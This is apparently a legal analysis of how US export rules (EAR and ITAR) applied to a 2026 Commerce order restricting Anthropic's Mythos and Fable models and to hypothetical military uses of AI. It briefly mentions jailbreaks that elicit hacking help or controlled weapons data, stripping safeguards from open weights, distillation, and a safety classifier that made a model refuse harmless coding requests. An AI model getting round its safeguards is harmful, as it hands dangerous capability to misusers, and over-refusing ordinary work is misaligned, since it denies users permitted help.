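On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which lifted the license requirement on Mythos for the organizations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor put the number of organizations at more than 100, including large companies and government agencies. American organizations had never needed a license for their American staff, so the main legal effect was that they no longer had to separate those employees from foreign colleagues. The letter left the restrictions on Fable in place. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

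The remaining controls ended on June 30, after 18 days. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick announced that neither model required a license, citing BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. Fable was available again the next day.

Lutnick based the decision on promises from Anthropic. According to Cyber Security News (2026), the company agreed to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. In its announcement, Anthropic offered government evaluators early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for joint research. It had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests,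 which blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also made Fable refuse more harmless requests during routine coding.

It isn't clear what would happen if Anthropic broke these promises. When BIS grants a license, it can attach conditions and punish an exporter that violates them. Here it withdrew the license requirement, so its most obvious remedy would be another letter. The threat of one may be enough, since Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on which further partners could have Mythos after the controls ended.

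### Emerging technology under § 4817

Lutnick's June 12 letter cited two legal grounds. One was § 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which directs Commerce to control emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security, if necessary through interim controls such as informing a person that a license is required. So Congress clearly expected Commerce to use letters like the one Anthropic received.

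But § 4817(b)(1) applies to technologies the government identified through the process in subsection (a). That process involves several agencies, requires them to consider how controls would affect the technology's development in the United States, and includes a public comment period. Commerce sent its letter three days after the models came out. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process and, if not, what allowed the department to skip it. In their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the capability of concern.

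Commerce would have a weak basis for this order if it relied on the public's chance to comment in November 2018. BIS requested comments then on a list of possible emerging technologies that included artificial intelligence and machine learning, but it was asking how to identify such technologies, and "artificial intelligence" is too broad a category to identify which models are essential to national security. Commerce could better argue that an interim control is pointless if officials must wait for comments while a dangerous product is already on sale. However, the statute seems to require identification before any control, even an interim one.

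The emergency powers statute, IEEPA, sets another limit by protecting "informational materials", such as books and films, from presidential bans. Harvard Law Review describes this as a limit on sanctions that does not apply to the EAR, but § 4817 has its own exception for technology that the same part of IEEPA protects. Legion, the legal technology firm that sued over the order, argued that Fable and its answers were informational materials. That argument is stronger for a finished book than for an answer generated on request.

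### Military intelligence under § 744.22

The other ground was § 744.22(b) of the EAR, which covers diversion to military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. This rule fits the government's stated fear reasonably well. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report in Reuters that officials are concerned that military intelligence services in those countries could misuse advanced models. Mayer Brown, otherwise skeptical of the order, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern a factual basis.

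The government's best argument for applying a rule about spies in a few countries to a nurse in Norway rests on the word "diversion". A Chinese intelligence officer could open an account with a Norwegian address, and Anthropic admitted that it could not tell who its users were. If any foreign account might belong to such an officer, officials could reasonably conclude that restricting only Chinese and Russian accounts would achieve very little.

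But the same officer could also claim to live in Ohio, and the order did not require a license for American users. The R Street Institute notes that the order also did not stop an American from asking Fable a question and forwarding the answer abroad. A rule based on nationality is a poor solution if nobody can check nationality, and this one worked only because Anthropic shut out everyone.

The wording of § 744.22(b) is another difficulty, because it allows BIS to require licenses for "specific" exports, reexports or transfers, and Commerce named two models but no recipients. The diversion argument hardly applies to Anthropic's foreign employees, whose identities the company knows. Letting a Canadian engineer in San Francisco open the weights would be a deemed export to Canada, which § 744.22 does not list. Rozenshtein warned that barring such employees could keep out researchers needed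 to fix the problem.

### Whether the order was lawful

Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, makes the general case for the government. The argument is that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they are meant to control. If officials believe that a jailbreak could give foreigners powerful hacking tools, it holds that they are prudent to stop access first and argue about the technical details later. Customers lose access for a few weeks if officials are wrong, whereas the harm from wrongly leaving the model available could be irreversible.

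That is a good argument for giving the government an emergency power. It does less to show that Congress has provided one, because both of the cited provisions authorize controls on exports, reexports and transfers, and ordinary use of a hosted model does not look like any of these. Mayer Brown adds that the letter never identified any item for which the models are "required" technology. (The word "models" does appear in the EAR's definition of technology, but it has been there since at least 1996.)

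Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown also cite the Remote Access Security Act as a sign that BIS lacked this power. The bill is weaker evidence than it may seem, because only one chamber has passed it and legislators sometimes vote to confirm a power that an agency arguably already has.

The government also has a problem with Fable whether or not letting the public use the model counts as releasing it to them. If it does, Anthropic could say that it published Fable on June 9, which would put the model outside the EAR. If it does not, there was no deemed export to license. The government could respond that Anthropic gave access only to registered users who had accepted its terms, so the release was restricted and the model was never published. It would still have to show that answering a prompt is a release.

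The order was probably lawful for weights that Anthropic might have sent to China or Russia, legally doubtful for its foreign employees, and probably beyond Commerce's authority for most ordinary users. Commerce could more easily have defended an order to keep the weights in the United States and block accounts traced to the countries in § 744.22, though the account blocks would still have depended on treating access as an export.

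No court decided these questions. Legion filed a complaint in Washington on June 23 asking the judge to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. ECRA also limits court challenges, so another customer might not get much further.

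### What followed

The government soon influenced another company's model release without sending a letter. On June 26, the day Mythos received a partial reprieve, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. According to Mayer Brown, OpenAI had shown officials the model's capabilities and limited the release at their request. OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

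OpenAI's decision was formally voluntary, under a June 2 executive order that set up a way for developers and the government to cooperate on new models. But the decision came two weeks after Commerce had shown what could happen to a company that refused a request. A voluntary arrangement also avoids the legal questions, because a company that agrees to limit its customers needs no license and has no order to challenge.

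Lutnick left open the possibility of further restrictions, writing in the June 26 letter that he might adjust the license requirements "should circumstances change". Commerce spokesman Benno Kass defended the June episode to Semafor as two weeks of diligent work that protected both security and American leadership in AI. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the possibility of another shutdown was a risk to Anthropic's plans to go public.

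Mayer Brown suggested that BIS instead define the capabilities that concern it and publish a control in the 0Y521 series, a temporary classification for unlisted items. Developers would then know in advance which models need a license. BIS used the series in January 2020 to control a type of software that automates the analysis of satellite images. Such a control would still not settle whether access to a hosted model is an export.

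The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not address that question in the summary of its November rule, and the rule's design fits poorly with the position Commerce took in June. If using an American model over the internet is an export, then using an American chip over the internet presumably is too, and BIS could have required licenses for renting chips instead of for moving them. It is hard to distinguish the cases on the ground that a model gives its user knowledge while a chip only does arithmetic, because that distinction depends on what the model's answers contain, and in June Commerce restricted the models regardless of what their answers contained.

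### Reaching published weights another way

Even clear authority over hosted models would not help BIS control weights that anyone can download. Khawam argued in September 2026 that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. The provider of a hosted model can close an account or add a safeguard the same day, but the publisher of an open model cannot recall the copies, and anyone who has one can train it further to remove its safeguards. BIS also could not send an is-informed letter about weights that have already been published, because these letters can cover only items subject to the EAR, and published weights are not.

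BIS could try to require a license for the release of weights that are still unpublished, but it is unclear whether that would work. The developer could argue that publication takes the weights outside the EAR, and a ban on publishing would invite a First Amendment challenge. The requirement would also not stop a lab in Beijing from publishing its own model.

Computing power is easier to control because it depends on physical goods. Anyone who downloads a model still needs chips to run it. The controls on 3A090 chips and on foreign data centers can therefore limit how many copies of a model a Chinese company runs and its capacity to train a stronger version, whoever made the original. They cannot stop a small team from running a modest model on a few gaming cards, which may be enough for some misuse.

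A foreign lab can distill an American model by prompting a hosted version, then publish the resulting weights. The provider's last good opportunity to intervene is while the lab is sending its prompts. Finding and closing the lab's accounts at that stage could do more than any later control on the published weights, and the provider doesn't need an export order to do it.

Some administration officials have suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called sanctions an option, and that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Export controls are an odd way to restrict Chinese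 models, because an American company that downloads one is importing it. BIS could put the lab that made a model on the Entity List, which would make it harder for the lab to get chips. But the government would need some other authority to stop Americans from using the model, such as sanctions or its rules on foreign information technology.

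## Where the arms rules reach AI models

Commerce struggled with hosted models partly because it had to identify an item that had moved. The State Department would have less trouble because the ITAR cover services as well as weapons and know-how. A developer can need State's approval to build a model for a weapon, train one on controlled military information, run a chatbot that gives such information to a foreigner, or help a foreign military use AI.

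In each case, a company can break the civil rules by accident. *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, a Just Security article by Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, describes the civil standard as strict liability, which means the government doesn't have to prove that the exporter knew it was breaking the rules. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must prove that the exporter acted willfully.

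### A targeting model for a rifle

Suppose a U.S. contractor trains a model that tracks a moving target through a rifle's camera and chooses when to fire. The rifle is a defense article because the U.S. Munitions List includes firearms specially designed to integrate fire control, automatic tracking or automatic firing. The model's weights are technical data because they are software directly related to the rifle.

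The contractor is the exporter if it sends the weights to a buyer in Norway or lets a French engineer in its Virginia office open the file. The ITAR have no equivalent of the EAR's exclusion for object code.

The list can also cover intelligence software that isn't part of a weapon. In August 2026, the State Department's notice *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2026) extended the current wording of Category XI's entry for intelligence software until August 30, 2028. State added this wording as a temporary measure in 2015 because exporters might have read the previous text as excluding some intelligence-analytics software. The entry would probably cover a model that a contractor builds to turn intercepted radio calls into intelligence reports.

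### Controlled drawings as training data

Suppose an aerospace company trains a model to spot design errors, using drawings of a fighter jet's landing gear. The drawings are technical data before training starts. If the company uploads readable copies to a server in Ireland, or hires people in India to label them, it has exported them and needs approval.

According to JD Supra, a dataset's classification depends on the information in it, not the file type, and simulation results based on controlled missions may also be controlled. It makes no difference whether the person who can open the files is an employee or a contractor.

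The weights of the finished model are harder to classify. If an engineer can prompt the model to reproduce the landing gear's dimensions, the weights contain the drawings in another format, rather like a compressed file. If the model has only learned to flag misplaced bolt holes and can't reproduce a drawing, the case for calling its weights technical data is weaker, although they may still be software directly related to the aircraft. The company could try to extract drawings from the model before sharing it, but failing wouldn't prove that nobody else could, so the cautious choice is to treat the weights like the drawings.

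An employee can create the same problem by pasting a controlled drawing into a public chatbot. The employer is probably the exporter if the chatbot's servers are abroad or foreign staff at the provider read the conversation. If the provider then trains on the conversation and its model reproduces the drawing for a foreign user, the provider may have made an unauthorized export too.

### A chatbot that describes a missile

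Suppose a user in Jakarta asks an American company's chatbot how to design the fins of an air-to-air missile. The chatbot could explain why fins steer a missile, because the ITAR exclude general engineering principles from their definition of technical data. But if it gives dimensions, materials and tolerances for a particular missile on the Munitions List, its answer could be technical data. The definition depends on what the information is for, so it applies whether a person or a model wrote the answer.

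The ITAR don't define "exporter". The user in Jakarta receives the information, so he can't be the exporter. Khawam and Schnabel conclude that the exporter is most plausibly the company that developed and deployed the model, because that company decides who gets access and what safeguards to use. They limit this conclusion to closed models that one company both develops and runs. If a startup downloads an open model and uses it to offer its own chatbot, the same reasoning suggests the startup is the exporter. If an American in Ohio gets the missile design from a chatbot and emails it to Jakarta, the American is the exporter, because giving technical data to a US person inside the United States is not an export.

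A user's jailbreak would not automatically excuse the provider. This seems harsh, because a company whose safeguards fail once has broken the same rule as a company with no safeguards. Officials could still treat the two differently when deciding on a penalty.

The Law Reform Institute's tests show that the problem exists but not how common it is. The testers asked straightforward questions and used no jailbreaks, so a determined user could probably get more. However, they didn't build anything to check whether the answers were right. A badly wrong missile design may not be technical data, because wrong measurements aren't required to build a missile, though this would be an awkward defense for a provider to rely on.

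### When the information is already public

A provider's better defense is that its model learned mostly from public sources. The ITAR exclude information in the public domain, but Lexaris' copy of the rules defines this as published information available through particular channels. These include bookstores, unrestricted subscriptions, public libraries, patent offices, open conferences in the United States, university research that is ordinarily published, and government-approved releases. The list doesn't mention websites, so a missile measurement found only on a hobbyist's website is public under Commerce's rules but not clearly public under State's.

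Khawam and Schnabel add that a model can combine scattered public facts into a design that nobody has published. They also argue that a reply to one user is not publication to the world. That argument matters only if the information is new. A passage from a library book is already in the public domain, even if the reader gets it from a chatbot. But the provider usually can't tell whether a given reply repeats a book or goes beyond it.

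### Tuning a model for a foreign air force

Suppose an engineer at an American AI company fine-tunes a commercial language model for the Polish air force. If the work helps the air force use or maintain defense articles, it is a defense service, and the company must first get State's approval, even if the engineer does all the work in the United States. The public domain exclusion doesn't remove this requirement, because section 124.1 of the ITAR requires approval even when the engineer relies only on public information.

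Much depends on what the air force wants the model to do. The table compares the current definition of a defense service with one that the State Department (2024) proposed in July 2024:

| The model's job | Current definition | 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about payroll | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| Predicting which F-16 parts will fail | Covered | Covered |
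| Planning air strikes | Very likely covered | Covered |
| Analyzing commercial satellite photos for intelligence officers | Unclear | Covered if the engineer's company gets paid |

A model's own classification doesn't settle whether helping with it is a defense service. According to the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2026) rule on missile defenses for civil aircraft, also from August 2026, helping a foreign person repair a listed aircraft is a defense service even if the repair involves only brakes that are under the EAR. By the same reasoning, the engineer in the F-16 example needs approval to help maintain the aircraft with a model that Commerce controls, even though JD Supra treats predictive maintenance as a typical dual-use application of AI.

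The 2024 proposal would go further by covering some help that involves no defense article. One new entry would cover paid assistance to a foreign government or force that "creates, supports, or improves intelligence activities", including by providing analysis. Another would cover help with organizing foreign forces, planning their operations or training them. The proposal would also refer explicitly to disabling or degrading defense articles, to make clear that the rules cover cyber services. State believes the current definition already covers such services, so an engineer who tunes a model to shut down an enemy's radar for a foreign air force could already be subject to the rules.

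The intelligence entry could also affect companies that run hosted models. If a foreign intelligence agency buys a chatbot subscription and uploads reports on troop movements, the provider is arguably being paid to supply analysis. The proposal would exempt information technology services that support ordinary business activities, including cloud software, but this exemption seems to fit routine tasks such as booking travel better than the analysis of intelligence reports. The provider could reply that it sells a tool and that the agency's officers do the analysis. State did write that merely exporting software is not a defense service, but a hosted provider uses the software to answer the customer's questions rather than exporting it.

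State predicted that the proposal would bring few new license applications. That prediction may have been reasonable for retired officers and specialist consultants, but it looks less reliable for AI companies with thousands of foreign government users. According to Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Regulatory Agenda Previews USML Updates ITAR Changes* (2025), industry groups called the proposal unclear and too broad, and warned that it would make license processing even slower. DDTC aimed to finish the rule in December 2025, but the old definition was still in force in September 2026.

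DDTC has made other changes to the ITAR. Stagg (2025), in *Recent ITAR Amendments Expand the U.S. Munitions List and Signal Further Expansion*, describes revisions to 15 of the list's 21 categories in 2025 and expects the list to keep growing. But Crowell & Moring (2026) reports that State narrowed the controls on some uncrewed underwater vehicles in September 2026. Khawam and Schnabel found no authoritative guidance from either DDTC or BIS on chatbot answers.

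### Whether the rules fit generative models

Khawam and Schnabel argue that both export control systems suit "discrete transfers of static information between known parties" but fit generative AI poorly. A contractor that emails a blueprint to a factory in Japan can classify the blueprint once, check who will receive it and apply for a license. A chatbot generates something new for each user, and its operator often doesn't know the user's nationality or location.

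Classifying technical information can also take an expert hours. Suppose a provider answers a billion prompts a day and flags one reply in a million for a two-hour review. It would need 250 full-time experts for the 1,000 daily reviews, and users would have to wait. The provider could instead block every question about aerospace, advanced manufacturing and other controlled fields, but this would make the product much less useful to students and engineers. If it neither reviews replies nor blocks questions, it risks breaking the law.

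The Cato Institute cited this argument in June 2026 as a reason to doubt that export law was meant to cover AI models. But Khawam and Schnabel think existing law clearly covers the models' outputs, and they complain that companies have no workable way to comply.

One reply is that export controls have always covered more than static documents. The ITAR cover conversations, so an engineer at a trade show can make an illegal export by answering a stranger's question. Defense companies train their engineers to avoid certain subjects, and AI companies can train models to do the same. The comparison is fair, but a model holds many conversations at once and can't look at a badge to see who is asking.

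Another reply is that some rules don't require anyone to classify each answer. *Don't Forget the Catch-All Basics of AI Export Controls*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, points to the EAR's long-standing bans on knowingly supporting missile programs and weapons of mass destruction. These bans fit the case of a provider that discovers what a customer is doing and keeps serving him, but they do little about an anonymous user who hides his purpose.

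The argument that the rules fit AI poorly is strongest for chatbot answers. A company that sends a file of weights is transferring a discrete item to a known recipient, and an engineer who tunes a model for the Polish air force knows the client. *Regulating transfers of AI algorithms, training data and models*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, accordingly looks for ways to improve export controls on AI rather than abandon them. It also notes that AI algorithms are usually open source, which suggests that data and trained models are better targets for controls.

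Khawam and Schnabel want the government to focus on the most sensitive technologies, be more flexible about the rest, and consider whether foreign models can already give the same answers. This seems sensible, and State could, for example, publish a short list of weapons subjects and promise not to penalize providers that take reasonable steps to block answers about them. But a badly designed rule could make things worse. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argue in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that rules meant to stop the spread of bioweapons may be increasing the risk from these weapons.

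### Storing encrypted weights and running them

Companies can use foreign data centers to store controlled data if they encrypt it properly. eCFR's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports* provides nearly the same exclusion as the EAR for unclassified technical data that a company sends or stores abroad with strong end-to-end encryption. The company must not deliberately send the data to an arms-embargoed country, send it from one, or give any third party the means to decrypt it. The rifle contractor could keep an encrypted backup of its targeting model in Ireland, provided the Irish data center never gets the key.

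The exclusion doesn't seem to cover running the model there. State's explanation of it in the Federal Register (2019) refers to transmission and storage, and the regulation doesn't mention processing. A server ordinarily has to decrypt the weights to run a model. Under the ITAR, using a password or key to decrypt technical data that is outside the United States is a release, and this kind of release is an export. The contractor would therefore apparently need approval to run the model in Ireland even if no foreign person saw the weights.

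Some newer processors keep data encrypted in memory and decrypt it only inside a protected part of the chip. A contractor could argue that nobody outside the chip can read the weights, but the chip in Ireland still decrypts them, so relying on this argument without a ruling from DDTC is risky. In theory, a computer can also work on data without decrypting it. That would fit the exclusion much better, but it is far too slow for large models.

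The contractor can avoid the problem by running the model in Virginia, as long as it keeps foreign staff away from the unencrypted files.

### If the State Department listed frontier model weights

If the State Department put the weights of the most capable general-purpose models in Category XXI, its holding category for unlisted articles, the rules for the targeting model would also apply to products with millions of ordinary users.

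**Foreign employees.** If State treated the weights as technical data, a lab would need approval before a foreign employee could open them. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models imposed a similar requirement. Commerce lifted it within weeks, but an ITAR listing could last for years. The ITAR count past citizenships, and State's policy is to deny exports to Iran, so approval would be especially hard to get for a Canadian engineer who used to be an Iranian citizen.

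Khawam and Schnabel recommend technology control plans for foreign staff who use powerful internal models. Under such a plan, a lab screens its staff, restricts access to the models and logs how staff use them. Defense contractors and universities already use these plans. The plans would probably be more disruptive at an AI lab, because a university can keep one controlled project in a locked room, while much of an AI lab's work involves its best model.

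**Overseas servers.** A lab would need approval to copy its weights to a data center in Ireland and run them there. It would probably also need approval to serve European customers from Virginia, even though the weights would stay in the United States. Helping a foreign person use a defense article is a defense service, and running a listed model for a customer in Berlin seems to qualify. State would therefore have a much stronger legal basis for restricting access to a hosted model than Commerce had in June.

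State usually authorizes a defense service through a technical assistance agreement, a contract that DDTC approves. This can work for a fighter jet program with a few foreign partners, but not for a chatbot that anyone with an email address can sign up for. State would have to write an exclusion for ordinary use or accept that most foreign customers would lose access.

Such an exclusion has a precedent. In its August 2026 rule on civil aircraft, State stopped requiring approval for some flights by planes with missile defenses, partly because the old requirement put American manufacturers at a disadvantage. State could similarly exempt answers from a hosted model while still controlling the weights. But the aircraft exception was for equipment State had already licensed for a known user, and a chatbot provider often doesn't know who its users are.

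Some customers in Australia and the United Kingdom could use an exemption that State made final in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Department of State publishes final rule finalizing AUKUS defense trade ITAR exemption* (2026). The exemption covers transfers within those two countries and the United States, but both parties must qualify. Hogan Lovells' *US Department of State issues final rule implementing AUKUS exemptions* explains that American companies must register with DDTC, and that national government departments in the partner countries are eligible. Britain's Ministry of Defence could probably get the weights this way, but a London bank could not do so without going through the approval process.

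The exemption also doesn't apply to anything on an Excluded Technology List. If State considered frontier models sensitive enough for the Munitions List, it might well add them to the Excluded Technology List too. The exemption doesn't cover customers in Germany or Japan.

**Published weights.** Posting listed weights online without approval would probably be an illegal export, because a public website is not one of the ITAR's named public domain channels. The developer could bring a First Amendment challenge, but weights are less clearly speech than source code that a person wrote.

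The new entry would also cover foreign models, because the ITAR's definition of a defense article includes foreign-made articles that fit the list. If a Chinese open model were capable enough to meet the entry, an American company that hosted it in Virginia would need approval to serve foreign customers. In principle, the company would even need a license to send a copy back to the Chinese lab that made the model.

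**Sales to China.** American developers can apparently sell weights to ordinary Chinese firms without a license. A listing would end that, because State's policy is to deny exports of defense articles to China, and the ITAR make no exception for civilian buyers. The ban would also apply to other products that contain the weights. A German carmaker that installed listed weights in its cars would need State's approval to sell those cars in China, and would almost certainly not get it.

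The listing would not move chips to the Munitions List. Nvidia could still apply to Commerce for permission to sell H200s to Chinese companies, which could use them to train their own models.

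## Licensing, foreign reach and court review compared

Whether an item is on the Munitions List or the Commerce Control List affects much more than which department reads the license application. The main differences are:

| | ITAR (State) | EAR (Commerce) |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Required of manufacturers and exporters | None |
| When a license is needed | Nearly always | Depends on item, destination, user and use |
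| Relief from licensing | Exemptions, mostly narrow | License exceptions, often broader |
| China | Policy of denial | Anything from no license to a presumption of denial |
| Foreign-made product with a US part | Control of the part continues, whatever its value | Usually covered only if controlled US content exceeds 25 percent, or 10 percent for a few countries |
| Foreign-made product without US parts | Mainly products made with US technical data or defense services | Foreign direct product rules |
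| Foreign employee | Every citizenship ever held, plus current permanent residency | Most recent citizenship or permanent residency |
| Notice to Congress | Before approval of large sales | For changes to the rules, but not for most licenses |
| Court review | None of the decision to list an item | None under most of the Administrative Procedure Act |

### Registration, licenses and exemptions

An American company that makes or exports defense articles, or provides defense services, must register with DDTC every year. Manufacturers must register even if they never export. The annual fee has started at $3,000 since January 2025. The EAR have no registration requirement, so Nvidia can design and export chips without registering with BIS.

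The ITAR exempt companies from registration if their only relevant business is producing unclassified technical data. If the State Department listed a lab's model weights as technical data, the lab might not have to register just for training the model. But it would have to register before applying for an export license.

For an item on the Munitions List, the destination makes little difference to whether the exporter needs permission. An exporter needs the State Department's approval to send a $40 fighter jet bracket to Britain unless an exemption applies. By contrast, whether an H200 needs a license depends partly on where it is going.

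Both systems let exporters ship without a license in some cases. The EAR's license exceptions include ones for temporary exports, replacement parts and shipments that are part of chip manufacturing. An exporter who meets the conditions usually doesn't have to ask BIS first. The ITAR's exemptions, such as the one for Australia and the United Kingdom, tend to depend more on who the parties are. Most exclude countries under an arms embargo.

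If State listed an AI model, an existing ITAR exemption would let American universities share its unclassified technical data without a license with foreign employees who work there full time, live in the United States throughout their employment and are not nationals of an embargoed country. The university would have to tell each employee in writing not to pass the data on. Private AI labs can't use this exemption, so a Canadian researcher might be able to open a listed file at Stanford but need a license to open it at Anthropic.

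### Policy toward China

State's policy is to deny exports of defense articles to China. After the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, Congress also passed a law suspending licenses for Munitions List exports to China. The President can lift the suspension only by reporting to Congress that China has made certain political reforms or that lifting it is in the national interest.

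Commerce has much more freedom than State. Many ordinary goods under the EAR need no license for China. Commerce eased its H200 policy in January 2026 without a vote in Congress, and it could tighten the policy again the same way. This lets officials respond quickly to new chips, but it also lets an administration reverse the policy for commercial or diplomatic reasons.

### A foreign-built server with an American part

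Suppose a company in Taiwan builds a server for testing radar equipment and sells it for $100,000. The server contains no advanced AI chips, but it includes an American circuit board worth $500.

If the board is on the Munitions List, the Taiwanese company needs State's approval to sell the server to a university in Malaysia or to a new owner in Taiwan. The board is only 0.5 percent of the server's value, but the ITAR set no minimum share. Lawyers call this the "see-through" rule, because officials look through the finished product to the parts inside. The company can usually avoid the requirement by replacing the board with one that isn't on the list, and some foreign manufacturers advertise their products as "ITAR-free" for this reason.

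Now suppose the board is an ordinary commercial part, and the server also contains $20,000 of American signal-processing cards that would need a license to go to Malaysia on their own. The EAR's *de minimis* rule compares the value of this controlled content with the value of the whole product:

$20,000 ÷ $100,000 = 20 percent

The limit for Malaysia is 25 percent, so the server is outside the EAR unless some other rule covers it. If the cards were worth $26,000, the server would be subject to the EAR, and the company would have to check whether it needed a license. The limit for Iran and a few other countries is 10 percent, according to BIS's *De minimis U.S. content*, so the server would be covered there even with the cheaper cards.

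The destination also affects which parts count. BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* define controlled content as American items that need a license, or a license exception, to go to the product's final destination. If the cards need neither for Germany, they count as zero on a sale to Germany. For certain sanctioned countries, even EAR99 parts count. The company must use fair market values and BIS does not let it depreciate them, so it can't value the cards at $5,000 just because its accountants have written them down.

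The EAR has no minimum for some products either. If the $500 board were a 600 series military item, the server would generally be subject to the EAR on its way to China, whatever the board's share of the value. The EAR also has no minimum for fast computers that contain certain American chips and are going to a group of countries that includes China, or for some chipmaking machines that contain a single American chip. The November 2026 rule on renting out computing power also removed the minimum for certain data centers.

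The EAR and ITAR are closest in how they treat the military and semiconductor products that worry officials most. They differ more over ordinary commercial products, where a foreign manufacturer can include a modest amount of American content without bringing the whole product under US law.

A server full of AI chips made by TSMC might contain no American-made hardware, so its *de minimis* percentage would be zero. The EAR would still cover it under the foreign direct product rule, because American technology or equipment helped make the chips. Other versions of the rule cover chips for supercomputers in China, foreign-made items for certain companies on the Entity List, and some foreign chipmaking machines.

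The ITAR have no rule that covers a foreign product merely because an American machine made it. They can, however, restrict a foreign product made with American military know-how. If State approves an agreement under which a Korean company uses American technical data to build missile parts, the agreement must restrict where the company sends those parts, even if every component is Korean. The ITAR do not cover a foreign-designed AI chip that is made without such know-how, contains no American parts and stays outside the United States. If State took over AI chips from Commerce, it would need a new rule to control the ones that TSMC makes for foreign designers.

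### A foreign employee with several nationalities

A hypothetical engineer was born a Russian citizen, gave up that citizenship when she became British, and later became a permanent resident of Singapore. She now works in California on a temporary visa. If her employer shows her EAR-controlled technology, it makes a deemed export to Singapore, because her residency there is more recent than her British citizenship. If it shows her ITAR technical data, it makes an export to Russia, Britain and Singapore.

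Her Russian citizenship is likely to decide the ITAR case, even if she left as a child, because Russia is under a US arms embargo. Commerce's approach is easier for employers and fairer to people who have emigrated. State's approach is more cautious about lasting ties to a former country, though past citizenship is a crude measure of such ties. Under both systems, the problem goes away if she becomes a US permanent resident.

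She might have an easier time working for a British defense company that has lawfully received the same data. The ITAR let a foreign company share unclassified data with employees of other nationalities within its own country if it has good safeguards against diversion. The company can meet this condition by having employees sign nondisclosure agreements and screening them for substantial contacts with embargoed countries, such as frequent travel or continuing business ties. Nationality alone does not disqualify anyone. An American employer can't use this exemption for its own foreign staff.

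These rules would be very hard to apply to the customers of a hosted model. During the June 2026 restrictions, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say it might collect users' citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer. Under the ITAR, Anthropic would also have needed their past citizenships, which a current passport doesn't show.

### Notice to Congress

State has to tell Congress about large commercial arms sales before it approves them. CustomsMobile's *Congressional certification pursuant to Section 36(c) of the Arms Export Control Act* lists the ITAR thresholds, which for most countries are $14 million for major defense equipment and $50 million for other defense articles and services. These thresholds are higher for NATO members, Australia, Israel, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. The threshold for certain firearms is $1 million.

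State must then wait at least 15 days if the sale is to NATO or one of the five allies, and 30 days for most other countries, according to FindLaw. It can skip the wait if an emergency requires the export. Congress can stop the sale by enacting a joint resolution. If State listed a frontier model and its developer wanted to sell a copy of the weights to an Emirati company for $60 million, Congress would have 30 days to object.

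In December 2025, Congress removed this notice requirement for transfers under the exemption for Australia and the United Kingdom, according to amendment notes in Counsel Stack's *Control of arms exports and imports*.

Congress can pass a joint resolution to block an arms sale, but the President can veto it, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Congress has never blocked a sale this way. In 2019, the first Trump administration declared an emergency to push through about $8 billion of arms sales to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. Congress passed three resolutions against some of the sales, Trump vetoed them, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. The notice to Congress still gives members time to ask questions and bargain over conditions, and it makes public some sales that officials might prefer to keep quiet.

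Commerce has no similar duty to notify Congress when it licenses chip sales to China. ECRA requires 30 days' notice only for some exports to countries that the United States designates as sponsors of terrorism, which do not include China. The President must also notify two congressional committees before amending the EAR and explain the proposed changes. An is-informed letter to one company does not amend the regulations, so this duty probably did not apply to the June order on Anthropic's models.

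### What a court can review

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) generally requires federal agencies to invite public comments on new regulations, and it lets courts overturn agency decisions that are arbitrary or lack a reasonable explanation. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* exempts Commerce's work under ECRA from most of the APA, apart from certain matters such as hearings on civil penalties.

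Suppose BIS refused a license because it mistook the buyer for a blacklisted company with a similar name. If the APA applied, the exporter could ask a court to make BIS reconsider, but under ECRA it would probably have to persuade BIS itself. BIS often asks for public comments, as it did on the November 2026 rule, but an exporter can't use the APA to make it do so.

Congress included the exemption in ECRA despite criticism of a similar one in earlier Commerce controls. In the early 1990s the National Academies pointed out that Commerce's statute at the time was the only major export control law that shielded officials from review under the APA. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies how other agencies work, called the exemption unnecessary and urged Congress to repeal it.

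Since 1989, section 38(h) of the AECA has barred courts from reviewing the government's designation of items as defense articles or services in its regulations. A company therefore can't get a product taken off the Munitions List by arguing in court that it has little military value.

But this bar is narrower than ECRA's exemption because it applies only to the listing, not to everything State does. A company could still argue that its product doesn't match the words of an entry, or that State broke its own rules in handling a license. In *United States v. Pulungan* (2009), a case about exporting riflescopes, a federal appeals court warned of serious constitutional problems if a defendant in a criminal trial couldn't challenge an official's unexplained classification. State would reply that courts should defer to it on foreign affairs and national security, as they often do.

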